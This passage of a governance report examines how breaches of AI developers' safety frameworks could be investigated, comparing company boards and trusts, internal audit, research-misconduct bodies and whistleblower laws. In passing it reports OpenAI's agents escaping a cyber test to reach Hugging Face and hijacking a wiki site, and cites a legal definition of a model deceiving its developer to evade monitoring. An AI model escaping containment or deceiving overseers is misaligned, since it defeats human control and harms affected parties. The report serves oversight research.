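The Long-Term Benefit Trust is more distant from management but has less direct control over releases. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, and Anthropic says trustees have no financial stake in it. In October 2026 the Trust had four members: the head of a global health organisation, the head of a security think tank, the economist Ben Bernanke and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive. Trustees who might later work for the company have a reason to stay on good terms with it, though there is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected Cuéllar's decisions as a trustee.

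The Trust's main power is to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. It can therefore replace directors who tolerate breaches, but that is a slow and drastic way to deal with a single release. The scaling policy also lets the Trust request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, and it requires Anthropic to brief the Trust regularly on training, tests and safeguards.

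The Trust has something like a veto in one situation. If a major part of Anthropic's case for going ahead with a dangerous model is that it adds little to the dangers competitors' models already pose, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and the Trust learns of their decision afterwards. There seems to be no public record of the Trust using this power or stopping a release in any other way.

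Accounts differ on whether the Trust can block anything else. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the Trust can block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic has not disclosed. An earlier description, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), mentions a right to advance notice of certain key actions, which gives trustees time to object but not a veto. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the trust agreement is not public.

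The Trust can lose its majority on the board when one of its seats is vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examined the board's seven seats in early October. The Trust elects four directors, but one of those seats was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. The shareholders' directors included Daniela Amodei and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, who has the deciding vote in a tie. If the board had split along those lines over an alleged breach, he could have decided the matter.

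The stock market filing would also give the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, though not on the directors whom the Trust elects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads this as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. He considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair given the trustees' backgrounds, although they can partly make up for their lack of expertise by ordering an external review. A simpler problem for complaints is that, under the scaling policy, noncompliance reports and the quarterly summaries go to the board, and nobody has to send them to the Trust.

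### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind relies on committees of its own leaders. Under the February 2025 version of its framework, internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council were to approve plans for dealing with a dangerous model. That year Shane Legg, a co-founder, led the first, and Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, co-chaired the second. The councils presumably have excellent access to information, but they are part of the management whose decisions a complaint would challenge. There appears to be no public record of either council stopping a release, and outsiders cannot tell whether either considered the Deep Think update.

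### How far a company can judge itself

Internal review is fast. Kolter's committee could delay models before their release, whereas outsiders complained about GPT-5.3-Codex and Grok only after release. Insiders also understand the systems and can examine them without first negotiating over trade secrets. Anthropic gives unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, any of whom might notice a false statement that redactions hide in the public version. Staff may also speak more freely to a colleague who wants to fix a problem than to an investigator who might pass their answers to a regulator.

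These advantages only help if the people with access are willing to act on what they see. On 27 June 2026, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to one of the company's cyber tests. Not For Private Gain quotes OpenAI's account that the responders, who had the access and the expertise, advised that stopping the test "was not required". This may have been an honest mistake. But a company in a hurry to test and release its models has a motive to err towards letting tests continue, much as universities have a motive to err in their own researchers' favour when they investigate them.

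Executives can also keep a matter from the reviewers. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in the Musk case that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told her the company's lawyers had decided that a new model did not need to go to the Deployment Safety Board, an internal review group. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, Murati answered "No", according to AI Directory. Musk's lawyer separately alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. An expert witness said that a board could not accept such conduct if the allegation was true, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. Murati's testimony alone does not prove that Altman lied, but it shows how much a review body depends on executives to bring cases to it.

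### An internal auditor who reports to the board

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, Jonas Schuett of GovAI argues that AI companies should divide responsibility for risk into three "lines", as is common in other large companies. The first line is the teams that build and release models, who manage the risks of their own work. The second is the risk and compliance specialists, who advise those teams and challenge their decisions. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the first two are doing their jobs. The auditors are employees, but they are independent of senior management and report directly to the board, usually through a committee.

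Schuett expects an internal audit team to find safeguards that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and offer whistleblowers another place to report concerns. He acknowledges that audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on how well the auditors spot problems.

At Anthropic, an audit team could investigate complaints in place of the Responsible Scaling Officer, who would then no longer examine decisions that he or she had approved. The team could report to the board's safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article about the stock market filing, names the committee's two members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust elected both, so complaints would reach directors whom neither the founders nor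 the investors had chosen. At OpenAI, auditors could give Kolter's committee a source of information other than management's briefings.

Audits would help most where the facts are in doubt. Auditors who routinely checked whether Anthropic's classifiers were running on all its traffic would have had a good chance of finding the gap on the contractor platforms in less than eleven months. They would have been less useful in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because they could have established which safeguards OpenAI had in place, but OpenAI would still have decided what its own clause meant.

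The proposal therefore only partly meets the objection to self-investigation. It protects the investigator from the executives who approved a release, but the board still decides what to do with the findings, and it is responsible for the company's commercial success as well as its safety. If the complaint is about the directors, the auditors would be investigating the people they report to. Internal audit reports are also normally confidential, so the public would learn of a breach only if the company chose, or was legally required, to disclose it.

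## How universities and governments judge research misconduct

A university investigating one of its own researchers has much the same conflict of interest as an AI developer investigating itself. To deal with this conflict, the United States has a federal office check the result of the university's investigation, while Denmark and Sweden send serious cases to a national board.

Research misconduct means inventing data (fabrication), manipulating or omitting it (falsification), or using other people's work without credit (plagiarism). This is much narrower than what a safety framework covers, and the accused is usually a person rather than an organisation. But universities and governments have decided hundreds of cases, so there is some evidence of how their procedures work in practice.

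### The American procedure

In the United States, institutions that take Public Health Service money for biomedical or behavioural research must follow the regulation 42 CFR Part 93. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) revised it in 2024, and the new version applies to allegations that institutions receive from January 2026. HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) sets out the stages of a misconduct case, and the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), part of HHS, supervises them.

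| Stage | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | A research integrity officer checks that the allegation falls under the rules and is credible and specific enough to pursue | None |
| Inquiry | The institution looks at the first evidence to decide whether to investigate; it cannot find anyone guilty yet | 90 days, or longer with written reasons |
| Investigation | The institution examines the records, interviews everyone involved and writes a report | Must begin within 30 days and finish within 180, unless ORI extends it |
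| Institutional decision | A second official, who cannot be the integrity officer, decides whether misconduct occurred | Within the same 180 days |
| ORI review | ORI checks the institution's work, then closes the case, settles it or makes its own finding | None |
| Appeal | The respondent, meaning the accused researcher, contests ORI's finding before an administrative law judge | 30 days to file; a ruling within 60 days of the last submission, though the judge can extend this |

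HHS proposed a 30-day limit for the assessment but left it out of the final rule, according to Axios' *HHS updates rules for probing research misconduct* (2024). The rule allows a total of 300 days for the inquiry and investigation, before ORI begins its review. Anthropic put five versions of its scaling policy into effect in less than half that time.

Whenever possible, the institution must collect the research records before or when it tells the accused researcher about the allegation. It then inventories the records, stores them securely and keeps them for seven years after the case ends. If the institution shows that the researcher knowingly destroyed relevant records after learning of the allegation, the destruction counts as evidence of misconduct. Refusing to hand over records that the researcher claims to have also counts as evidence.

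To find misconduct, the institution or HHS must prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the researcher departed significantly from accepted practice, and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Recklessness here means indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Honest error and differences of opinion do not count as misconduct. HHS proposed barring institutions from accepting honest error as an explanation at the inquiry stage, but dropped the proposal after commenters objected that it would unfairly burden respondents and institutions. A university can therefore close a case early by finding honest error, the outcome that suits it best, although it must keep enough documentation for ORI to check its reasons later.

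Respondents get considerable protection. They can read the transcripts of witness interviews and have 30 days to comment on the draft report, and ORI's findings have no effect while an appeal is under way. But the judge who hears the appeal looks only at the existing record and considers only whether ORI's finding was reasonable and free of serious error. The judge's ruling is a recommendation, which a senior HHS official can reject. Complainants have far fewer rights. The institution does not have to tell them whether it will investigate, and they cannot appeal.

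ORI's influence over universities comes from money. HHS agencies may release research grants only to institutions with an active "research integrity assurance" on file with ORI, a promise to have a misconduct procedure and follow it. If an institution breaks this promise, ORI can reprimand it, monitor it closely, have HHS take over its cases, or revoke the assurance. HHS can also try to recover grant money spent on fraudulent work, and ORI must refer suspected civil fraud to the Justice Department or another investigative body. Universities can face such claims themselves. The Scientist's *office of research integrity* page lists a story that Duke University was to settle a case over allegedly fake data used to win grants.

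### Few federal findings

ORI received 713 allegations in 2024 (ORI, *Annual Report CY 2024*, 2025) and 446 in 2025 (ORI, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026). It opens a case only when an institution sends it a completed investigation report, so most allegations never become cases, and those that do may become cases in a later year. The table shows how the closed cases ended. The 2024 breakdown comes from a summary of that year's report by two lawyers, Martin and Merrill (2026).

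| Outcome | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed before a full investigation | 39 | 50 |
| Institution found no misconduct, and ORI agreed | 31 | 43 |
| Institution found misconduct, but ORI declined to make its own finding | 43 | 82 |
| ORI found misconduct | 6 | 2 |
| Total closed | 119 | 177 |

The two federal findings in 2025 account for only a small part of the misconduct that came to light. In another 82 cases, almost two-thirds of those that had gone through a full investigation, the university had found misconduct, but ORI decided either that a separate federal finding was unwarranted or that the university's own penalties were enough. ORI therefore mostly reviews other people's decisions. HHS proposed to let ORI publish notices about investigations that ended without a federal finding, but dropped the plan after many commenters complained of overreach and breaches of confidentiality.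 The public may never hear of many of these cases unless the university discloses them.

It is harder to tell whether universities clear guilty researchers. ORI agreed with all 43 of the acquittals it closed in 2025, which is mildly encouraging, but it usually works from a record the university compiled. Its 2025 report also omits how often it sent investigations back for more work and how long cases took. Even the size of the backlog is unclear. ORI reported carrying 38 cases into 2024 and 231 into 2025, although it closed slightly more cases in 2024 than it opened. It probably changed how it counts cases.

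The number of federal findings also seems to depend on ORI's staffing and leadership. ORI published seven findings in 2016, three in 2021 and two in 2025, according to The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025*. A spokesperson attributed the low number in 2021 partly to the pandemic and staffing problems. The drop in 2025 drew attention to staff cuts and turnover in ORI's leadership. If an outside reviewer has too few staff, it can end up leaving nearly every decision to the institutions it supervises, even if the rules haven't changed.

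### Sweden takes the decision away from universities

Until 2020, Swedish universities and other research bodies judged all allegations against their own researchers and had no shared definition of misconduct. The government concluded that they handled similar suspicions too differently and that people had reason to doubt the results, because a university had to investigate impartially while protecting its own reputation (Npof, *Årlig rapport 2024*, 2025). The National Board for Assessment of Research Misconduct (Npof) has decided serious cases since January 2020. Its chair must be a current or former judge, and its other members are senior researchers.

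A Swedish university must now refer a case to the board whenever misconduct "may be suspected", which lawmakers intended as a very low threshold. Anyone else can complain to the board directly, even anonymously if the board can still investigate. Lawmakers wanted this route partly to prevent cases from stalling inside a university.

Lawmakers had expected the board to receive about 15 cases a year, but it received 46 in 2020, according to Universitetsläraren's *More found guilty of research misconduct* (2023). Eleven of those were old cases that universities had already begun. In its first five years the board received 201 cases, of which 124 came from individuals and others outside the formal handover. It decided 185. It dismissed 57 of these without judging the substance, mostly because they fell outside the law. Of the 128 it examined fully, it found misconduct in 33, or about a quarter,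 and cleared everyone in the other 95.

In 2024 the board found misconduct in eleven cases, about half of which began with a direct complaint. Some of these cases might have reached the board anyway, because universities sometimes report the same matter. But a system that relied only on universities to refer their own researchers would probably have missed several. It is impossible to tell whether the board finds more misconduct than universities did before 2020, because universities had no common definition of it then.

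The Swedish board considers what happened separately from whether anyone is to blame. It first asks whether there was fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, then whether it was a serious departure from good practice, and only then whether the researcher acted intentionally or with gross negligence. In seven of the sixteen cases in which it cleared everyone of misconduct in 2024, the board found fabrication, falsification or plagiarism that seriously departed from good practice, but no intent or gross negligence. The universities in those seven cases still had to report to the board on what they were doing about the problem, within six months of the decision becoming final.

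The employer, not the board, decides on any punishment, and universities mostly respond with training and information. The process can take well over a year. In April 2024 the board found that a professor at Halmstad University had intentionally plagiarised a student's report. The professor appealed to three successive bodies, and the finding became final only around October 2025, when the university asked another board to consider dismissal, according to Halmstad University's *Misconduct in research is handed over to the Government Disciplinary Board* (2025).

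Judges have also disagreed with the board on appeal. By the end of 2024, courts had considered twelve appeals in substance and upheld the board's decision in eight. In the other four, they cleared researchers whom the board had found guilty, or cleared some and convicted others. One dispute concerns whether an alteration must affect a study's results to count as falsification. The board thinks it need not. An appeal court disagreed, but a lower court has continued to side with the board. Complainants have tried to appeal almost as often as respondents, but the courts reject their appeals because they are not parties to the case.

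### Denmark's smaller caseload

Denmark also has a national board, made up of a High Court judge, who chairs it, and eight professors. According to its annual report, Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed's *Årsberetning 2025* (2026), the board received seven cases in 2025 and decided eleven. It found misconduct in two and sent five back to the institutions, which handle less serious "questionable research practice" themselves.

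The Danish board asks whether a violation mattered to the research. It found no misconduct in one doctoral thesis with 38 plagiarised passages, because most of them were in a background chapter and none were in the author's own analysis. In another case it found misconduct over nine passages, because some of them were in the analysis. Both decisions are defensible, but the board had to judge how important each passage was as well as count them.

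Denmark's board must reject a case within three months or finish it within twelve, unless special circumstances justify more time, according to ENRIO's *Country Report Denmark*, a summary by the European network of research integrity offices. The board received the case of the 38 passages on 25 June 2025 and decided it on 15 December (Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed's *Afgørelse*, 2025). Another case took from late October 2025 to early May 2026. Each took about six months, but two cases are too few to give a reliable average. Sweden's board ruled in March 2024 on a case that it had registered in 2022. The case involved twenty researchers, and the board found four of them guilty (Npof's *Decision regarding research misconduct*, 2024).

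Sweden's board says one reason for delays is that it struggles to find experts. The work is demanding and does little for a career, and experts in a small field risk falling out with colleagues. Sometimes nobody suitable in Sweden or its neighbours would take the job. Anyone judging AI companies would probably find it even harder to recruit experts, because many of the people who understand dangerous-capability tests work for the companies or hope to.

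### Which parts would work for AI developers

The duty to secure records before warning the accused seems the easiest rule to borrow. It would have helped in the dispute over Google's Deep Think update. But a university takes records from a professor's laboratory, while an accused AI company would be taking them from itself. Someone who had no part in the disputed release, such as an internal auditor or an outside investigator, would have to collect them. A rule that treats deliberate destruction of records as evidence of a breach would also help.

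Seizing records does not help if nobody kept them. The Danish board once considered a case about measurements that colleagues could not reproduce. Because the researcher had kept poor records, the board could not tell whether the cause was a misunderstanding or deliberate deception, and it made no finding of misconduct. Anthropic's usual review systems had a similar gap for its contractors' chats. If a developer promised in its safety framework to keep certain logs, such cases would be much easier to judge, and failing to keep the logs would be a breach that an investigator could prove.

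Dividing a case into stages would also suit AI companies. An inquiry lets an institution drop weak complaints without finding anyone guilty, and its written reasons let others check that it did not drop a strong one. A first inquiry into the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex could have been quick, because the disputed clause and OpenAI's explanation were both public. But the American time limits are far too long for AI companies. A company could release several models in 300 days, and each release might make the original complaint seem less relevant.

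Under the American rules, nobody may both run an investigation and decide its outcome. Anthropic does not divide its Responsible Scaling Officer's duties this way. The rule gives only modest protection, since both officials work for the same university. HHS recognises that very small institutions may be unable to investigate without a conflict of interest. They can file a simpler statement instead of a full procedure, but they must then report every allegation to ORI, which works with them on how to handle it. Large AI developers have plenty of staff, but they may also have nobody independent enough to investigate if the chief executive approved the disputed release.

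Outside review of internal investigations is probably the most valuable part of the American system. Under such review, an AI company could still investigate quickly and use its technical knowledge, but it would have a reason to investigate properly. The reviewer must be able to do more than read the final report. ORI can demand further records, do its own analysis and tell an institution to correct its work, and HHS can open its own investigation at any time. Sweden's experience suggests also letting employees and outsiders complain directly to the reviewer, so that the company doesn't control which cases the reviewer sees.

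### When the respondent is a company

Misconduct cases center on the researcher's personal fault, so they are a poor model for some breaches of a safety framework. The Danish board considered a grant application with eight fictitious references produced by generative AI. An outside consultancy was responsible for the section containing them, and twenty partners had worked on the application. The board held that using invented references without disclosing them is fabrication, but it cleared the accused researchers because they had not acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

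Many failures at an AI company would involve several people's oversights, none of them necessarily serious enough to condemn one employee. Anthropic's classifier gap was probably a failure of this kind. If a finding required intent or recklessness by a named person, an adjudicator might never be able to make one. Since the company made the promise, an adjudicator should be able to find that the company broke it even if everyone acted in good faith, and treat honest error as a reason for a lighter penalty. The Swedish sequence of questions comes close to this, because the board can record a serious departure from good practice and trigger a duty to report on it without finding anyone guilty of misconduct.

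Intent would still matter for some accusations. Mistakenly describing a safeguard as active is different from doing so while knowing it is switched off. One can also reasonably argue for leniency over differences of opinion, since experts can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. But OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex was a difference of opinion about its own rule. If such a difference were enough to end a case, a company could escape most findings by writing ambiguous clauses.

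The other main difference is that a reviewer would have less leverage over an AI developer than over a university. A university that lost its research integrity assurance would lose access to the federal health grants that much of its research depends on. The leading AI developers get most of their money from customers and investors, so a reviewer could not threaten them in the same way. The existing bodies would also have little authority over them. Sweden's law does not cover research at wholly private companies. The American rules cover industrial laboratories only if they seek or receive Public Health Service support, and the rules deal with fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, not broken safety promises.

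ORI also reviews the conduct of institutions themselves. Its compliance reviews examine whether a university followed its own procedure and whether it retaliated against a whistleblower, and the office handled 18 of them in 2025. A similar review of an AI company could check whether it preserved the logs, kept the executives who approved a release out of the investigation and finished on time. The reviewer could find that the company had failed to investigate properly without deciding whether a risk was "sufficiently minimized". In February 2026, such a review would have left the meaning of OpenAI's clause unresolved, but it could have established whether anyone independent of the release had examined the complaint.

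## Whistleblowers and the channels open to them

A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing, either within the organisation or to someone outside it. The outsiders who have accused AI developers of breaking their safety frameworks worked mostly from documents the companies chose to publish. An employee may also have seen test logs, security alerts and the messages in which managers decided to go ahead.

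That access would have helped in the dispute over Google's Deep Think. The Midas Project had to infer which model Google was running, while engineers working on Deep Think presumably knew. Insiders can also speak sooner. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site, and the company reportedly knew for months but disclosed it only after independent researchers did. An employee who knew could have told a regulator months earlier.

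Insiders are most useful for exposing missing safeguards and false statements about compliance, which leave few public traces. They are less useful when a clause is vague, because even someone who knows exactly what OpenAI did has no definition of "sufficiently minimized" to judge it against. An engineer may also know that one team skipped a test but not that another team ran it. Someone still has to investigate the report, and who does so depends largely on where the employee takes it.

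### Where an employee can take a report

The table covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. The most important laws there are SB 53, the state's AI safety law, and section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, its general whistleblower law.

| Route | Protection from retaliation | Who investigates | What the reporter learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager or company hotline | SB 53 for staff who handle serious risks; the general law for other employees who report illegality | The company | Monthly updates, if risk staff use the anonymous channel that large developers must provide |
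| Board | Probably the same, since directors have authority over staff | Directors, or people they appoint | No separate right to an answer |
| State Attorney General or a federal agency | The same two laws | The agency, if it chooses to | No right to an answer under SB 53 |
| Legislature | The general law protects testimony to a public inquiry if it reveals illegality; SB 53 does not name legislatures | Committees, through hearings | Whatever the committee makes public |
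| Press or an outside safety group | None under SB 53 | Journalists or researchers, without legal powers | Whatever they publish |

Reporting to a manager is usually the fastest way to get a safeguard switched back on, but like any internal review, it is a poor way to establish that the company broke its promise. A regulator may be able to demand documents, but an employee who reports to one can wait a long time without hearing anything. Starting in 2027, SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish a yearly summary of whistleblower reports, anonymised and aggregated. Unless the Attorney General sues, the employee may never find out whether the report led to any action.

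Legislators and journalists can attract attention that a hotline cannot. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could become too powerful for people to control. Julie Menin, Speaker of the New York City Council, then asked him to testify on 5 October, as the council considered a package of AI bills, and urged other AI whistleblowers to come forward (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, The Straits Times, 2026). *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that the warnings from Anthropic insiders led one House Democrat to call for action "with urgency". Such publicity may produce better laws, but a hearing does not normally end in a finding that a company broke a particular clause, and the company has no formal opportunity to rebut the charge.

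### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 protects any employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives such an employee two grounds for a protected report. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of the following:

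- The developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, certain unsupervised crimes or cyberattacks, or a model escaping control.
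- The developer has violated SB 53's own safety and transparency rules.

The employee may take the report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The developer may not punish the employee for reporting or use a contract to prevent it.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel. Each month, they must update the person who made the report on the investigation and their response. Every quarter, they must share the reports and responses with officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. Anthropic had already promised its board quarterly updates in its policy, but the monthly updates improve on a process in which an engineer might hear nothing after making a report.

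An employee who sues over retaliation has to show, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the protected report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. This rule helps employees because the company has most of the records about why it dismissed them. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the punishment would discourage other staff from speaking up.

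The main weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protection is its narrow coverage. Early drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, but legislators narrowed the protection to risk staff in amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, according to the San Francisco Public Press. A California Assembly analysis also lists the removal of contractors among the changes. Contractors had access to the Anthropic platforms on which the weapons classifiers were off for eleven months. If one of them had noticed Claude answering questions it should have blocked, SB 53 would not have protected them for reporting it.

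Other people may have some protection under the general law, which SB 53 leaves in place. In section 1102.5, as reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), "employer" includes certain client employers, businesses that use workers supplied by another company. Some contractors might therefore qualify, though they would probably have to litigate to find out. Critics also expect litigation over SB 53's remedies. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for not providing compensatory or punitive damages, although a successful employee can recover legal fees.

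### When a broken policy is not a broken law

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report illegality. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", complaining that such laws did not help them because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in vested OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

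SB 53 has closed part of this gap. It requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish under the Act, so a developer that breaks its framework also breaks the law, and an employee may report the breach even if nobody is in danger. Sayidali and colleagues overlook this when they write that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold.

The employee does not have to be right, either. "Reasonable cause to believe" should be enough to protect someone who had reported OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.3-Codex, even if a court later accepted OpenAI's reading of the disputed clause. An ambiguous clause may let the company avoid a penalty, but the ambiguity alone should not remove the employee's protection.

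A company with revenue below $500 million has no duty under SB 53 to follow a framework, so an employee who reports that it broke a voluntary one may not be reporting anything illegal. The same can happen at a large company if the broken promise appears only in a voluntary document. For example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework overlap, but an employee could easily report a violation of the policy that does not violate the framework. Reporting is harder still when a company relaxes a rule before doing what it prohibited. The company must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but if it does, an employee who thinks the change is reckless can complain only about the danger.

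In all these cases, California's risk staff have to rely on the first ground and argue that they reasonably feared a catastrophe. Other employees in the state have no comparable protection for reporting a lawful danger. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who foresaw that OpenAI's models might escape from a cybersecurity test and reach Hugging Face. The actual intrusion caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so the employee would have had to show a reasonable fear of something much worse or identify a rule in OpenAI's framework that the test violated.

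### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the bill would protect staff at AI companies who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public or to national security. The danger would not have to be unlawful or meet a minimum number of deaths or dollars in damage. Government employees have had protection under this standard for decades. The bill would also bar companies from making staff agree in advance to take retaliation disputes to private arbitration, out of public view.

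Grassley's bill had not become law by late August 2026, and it will lapse if it has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, and extended them to contractors, in an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. Sayidali and colleagues thought the defence bill gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions.

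The federal bill would most help employees worried about a risk that no rule covers. It would do less for someone who discovers that a company missed a reporting deadline, because a missed deadline is rarely a substantial danger. SB 53 protects employees who report the missed deadline if it is in the company's published framework, so the two laws would complement each other fairly well.

### Reporting to the European AI Office

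In the European Union, insiders can report directly to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Its reporting tool is open to people with a professional connection to a model's provider, who can send documents anonymously in any official EU language. A secure inbox lets them follow their report's progress and answer questions without revealing who they are, according to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The office should give feedback on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. This is slower than the monthly updates under SB 53, but the feedback comes from the regulator rather than the accused company.

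Since 2 August 2026, the EU Whistleblower Directive has also covered reports of AI Act violations. Before then, confidentiality was usually the whistleblower's main protection. The AI Office's enforcement began on the same date, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), so there has been little time for cases to show how well the system works.

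The directive is broader than SB 53 in two ways. It protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. It also protects people who go to the press, if they first reported to the authorities and saw no appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe the public faces imminent danger. But it covers only reports of suspected breaches of EU law, and whistleblowers rely on the courts of EU member states to enforce it. An engineer in San Francisco can probably send a report to Brussels, but the directive might be of little help if OpenAI or Anthropic then fired them.

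Outsiders have a separate complaints tool, according to guidance from Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank. Anyone can use it, but not anonymously, and the complaint must concern an AI system that the AI Office supervises directly.

### What companies promise their own staff

OpenAI published its general whistleblowing policy, the Raising Concerns Policy, in 2024. It lets staff report violations of the law or of company policy, offers an anonymous hotline and prohibits retaliation. The Preparedness Framework refers employees to this policy if they suspect a violation of the framework. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy.

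Anthropic has since published its policy on noncompliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy. It is narrower than OpenAI's but gives more detail on what happens to a complaint. Anthropic's procedure would probably be clearer to an employee with a complaint about the safety framework, but OpenAI's might be better for one who is unsure whether the problem is a safety breach, a legal violation or something else.

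Google's public code of conduct also prohibits retaliation and lists where staff can raise concerns, but it was written for a very large company and has no special procedure for the Frontier Safety Framework. In August 2025, xAI's framework offered whistleblowers little more than an assurance that employees could raise concerns with government agencies about imminent threats.

None of these documents entitles a whistleblower to a decision by someone outside the company. They also depend on the employer to honour its own ban on retaliation, and the dismissals at OpenAI show how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether an employer has done so.

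### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all members of its safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was also the technical contact for METR's outside review of it. Wang was a programme manager.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired mishandled sensitive information. It first said they had done so "outside established company procedures", and later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 9 October it wrote that it had acted after "a thorough investigation" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about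 safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

 OpenAI has not published the details. Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, as Nolan notes.

The three researchers responded in a letter on 8 October and in separate posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." According to the letter, Balesni, who worked with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang wrote that OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that its IT staff had not completed her request to remove it. The three also denied leaking concerns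 to The Information about monitoring the Astra model.

They argue that such abrupt, poorly explained dismissals make the remaining staff afraid to speak, and they fear OpenAI will use the affair to restrict outside auditors. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Korbak may have talked to METR in good faith, as part of his job, and still have broken OpenAI's rules on what he could share. To settle the matter, an investigator would need the messages, the rules in force, the terms of METR's access, and evidence of how OpenAI had treated other staff who broke the same rules. No outsider appears to have examined all of these. The chilling effect depends less on which account is right, because employees who cannot tell what their colleagues did wrong have good reason to be cautious.

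Greg Casar, a member of Congress, said it looked as though OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, wrote on X that he had no firm opinion on the dismissals. He said California law protects disclosures to government or within the company, but he knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety groups. If the researchers had also raised safety concerns with their managers, SB 53 might protect those reports. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed the researchers anyway.

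Bullock thinks the law probably should not protect disclosures to outside groups. That seems reasonable when an employee chooses the group on their own, but less so when the group is an evaluator the company has invited. Staff who work with an evaluator need to know what they may share, and putting this in a written agreement would protect both them and the company's secrets.

### Evidence from other companies

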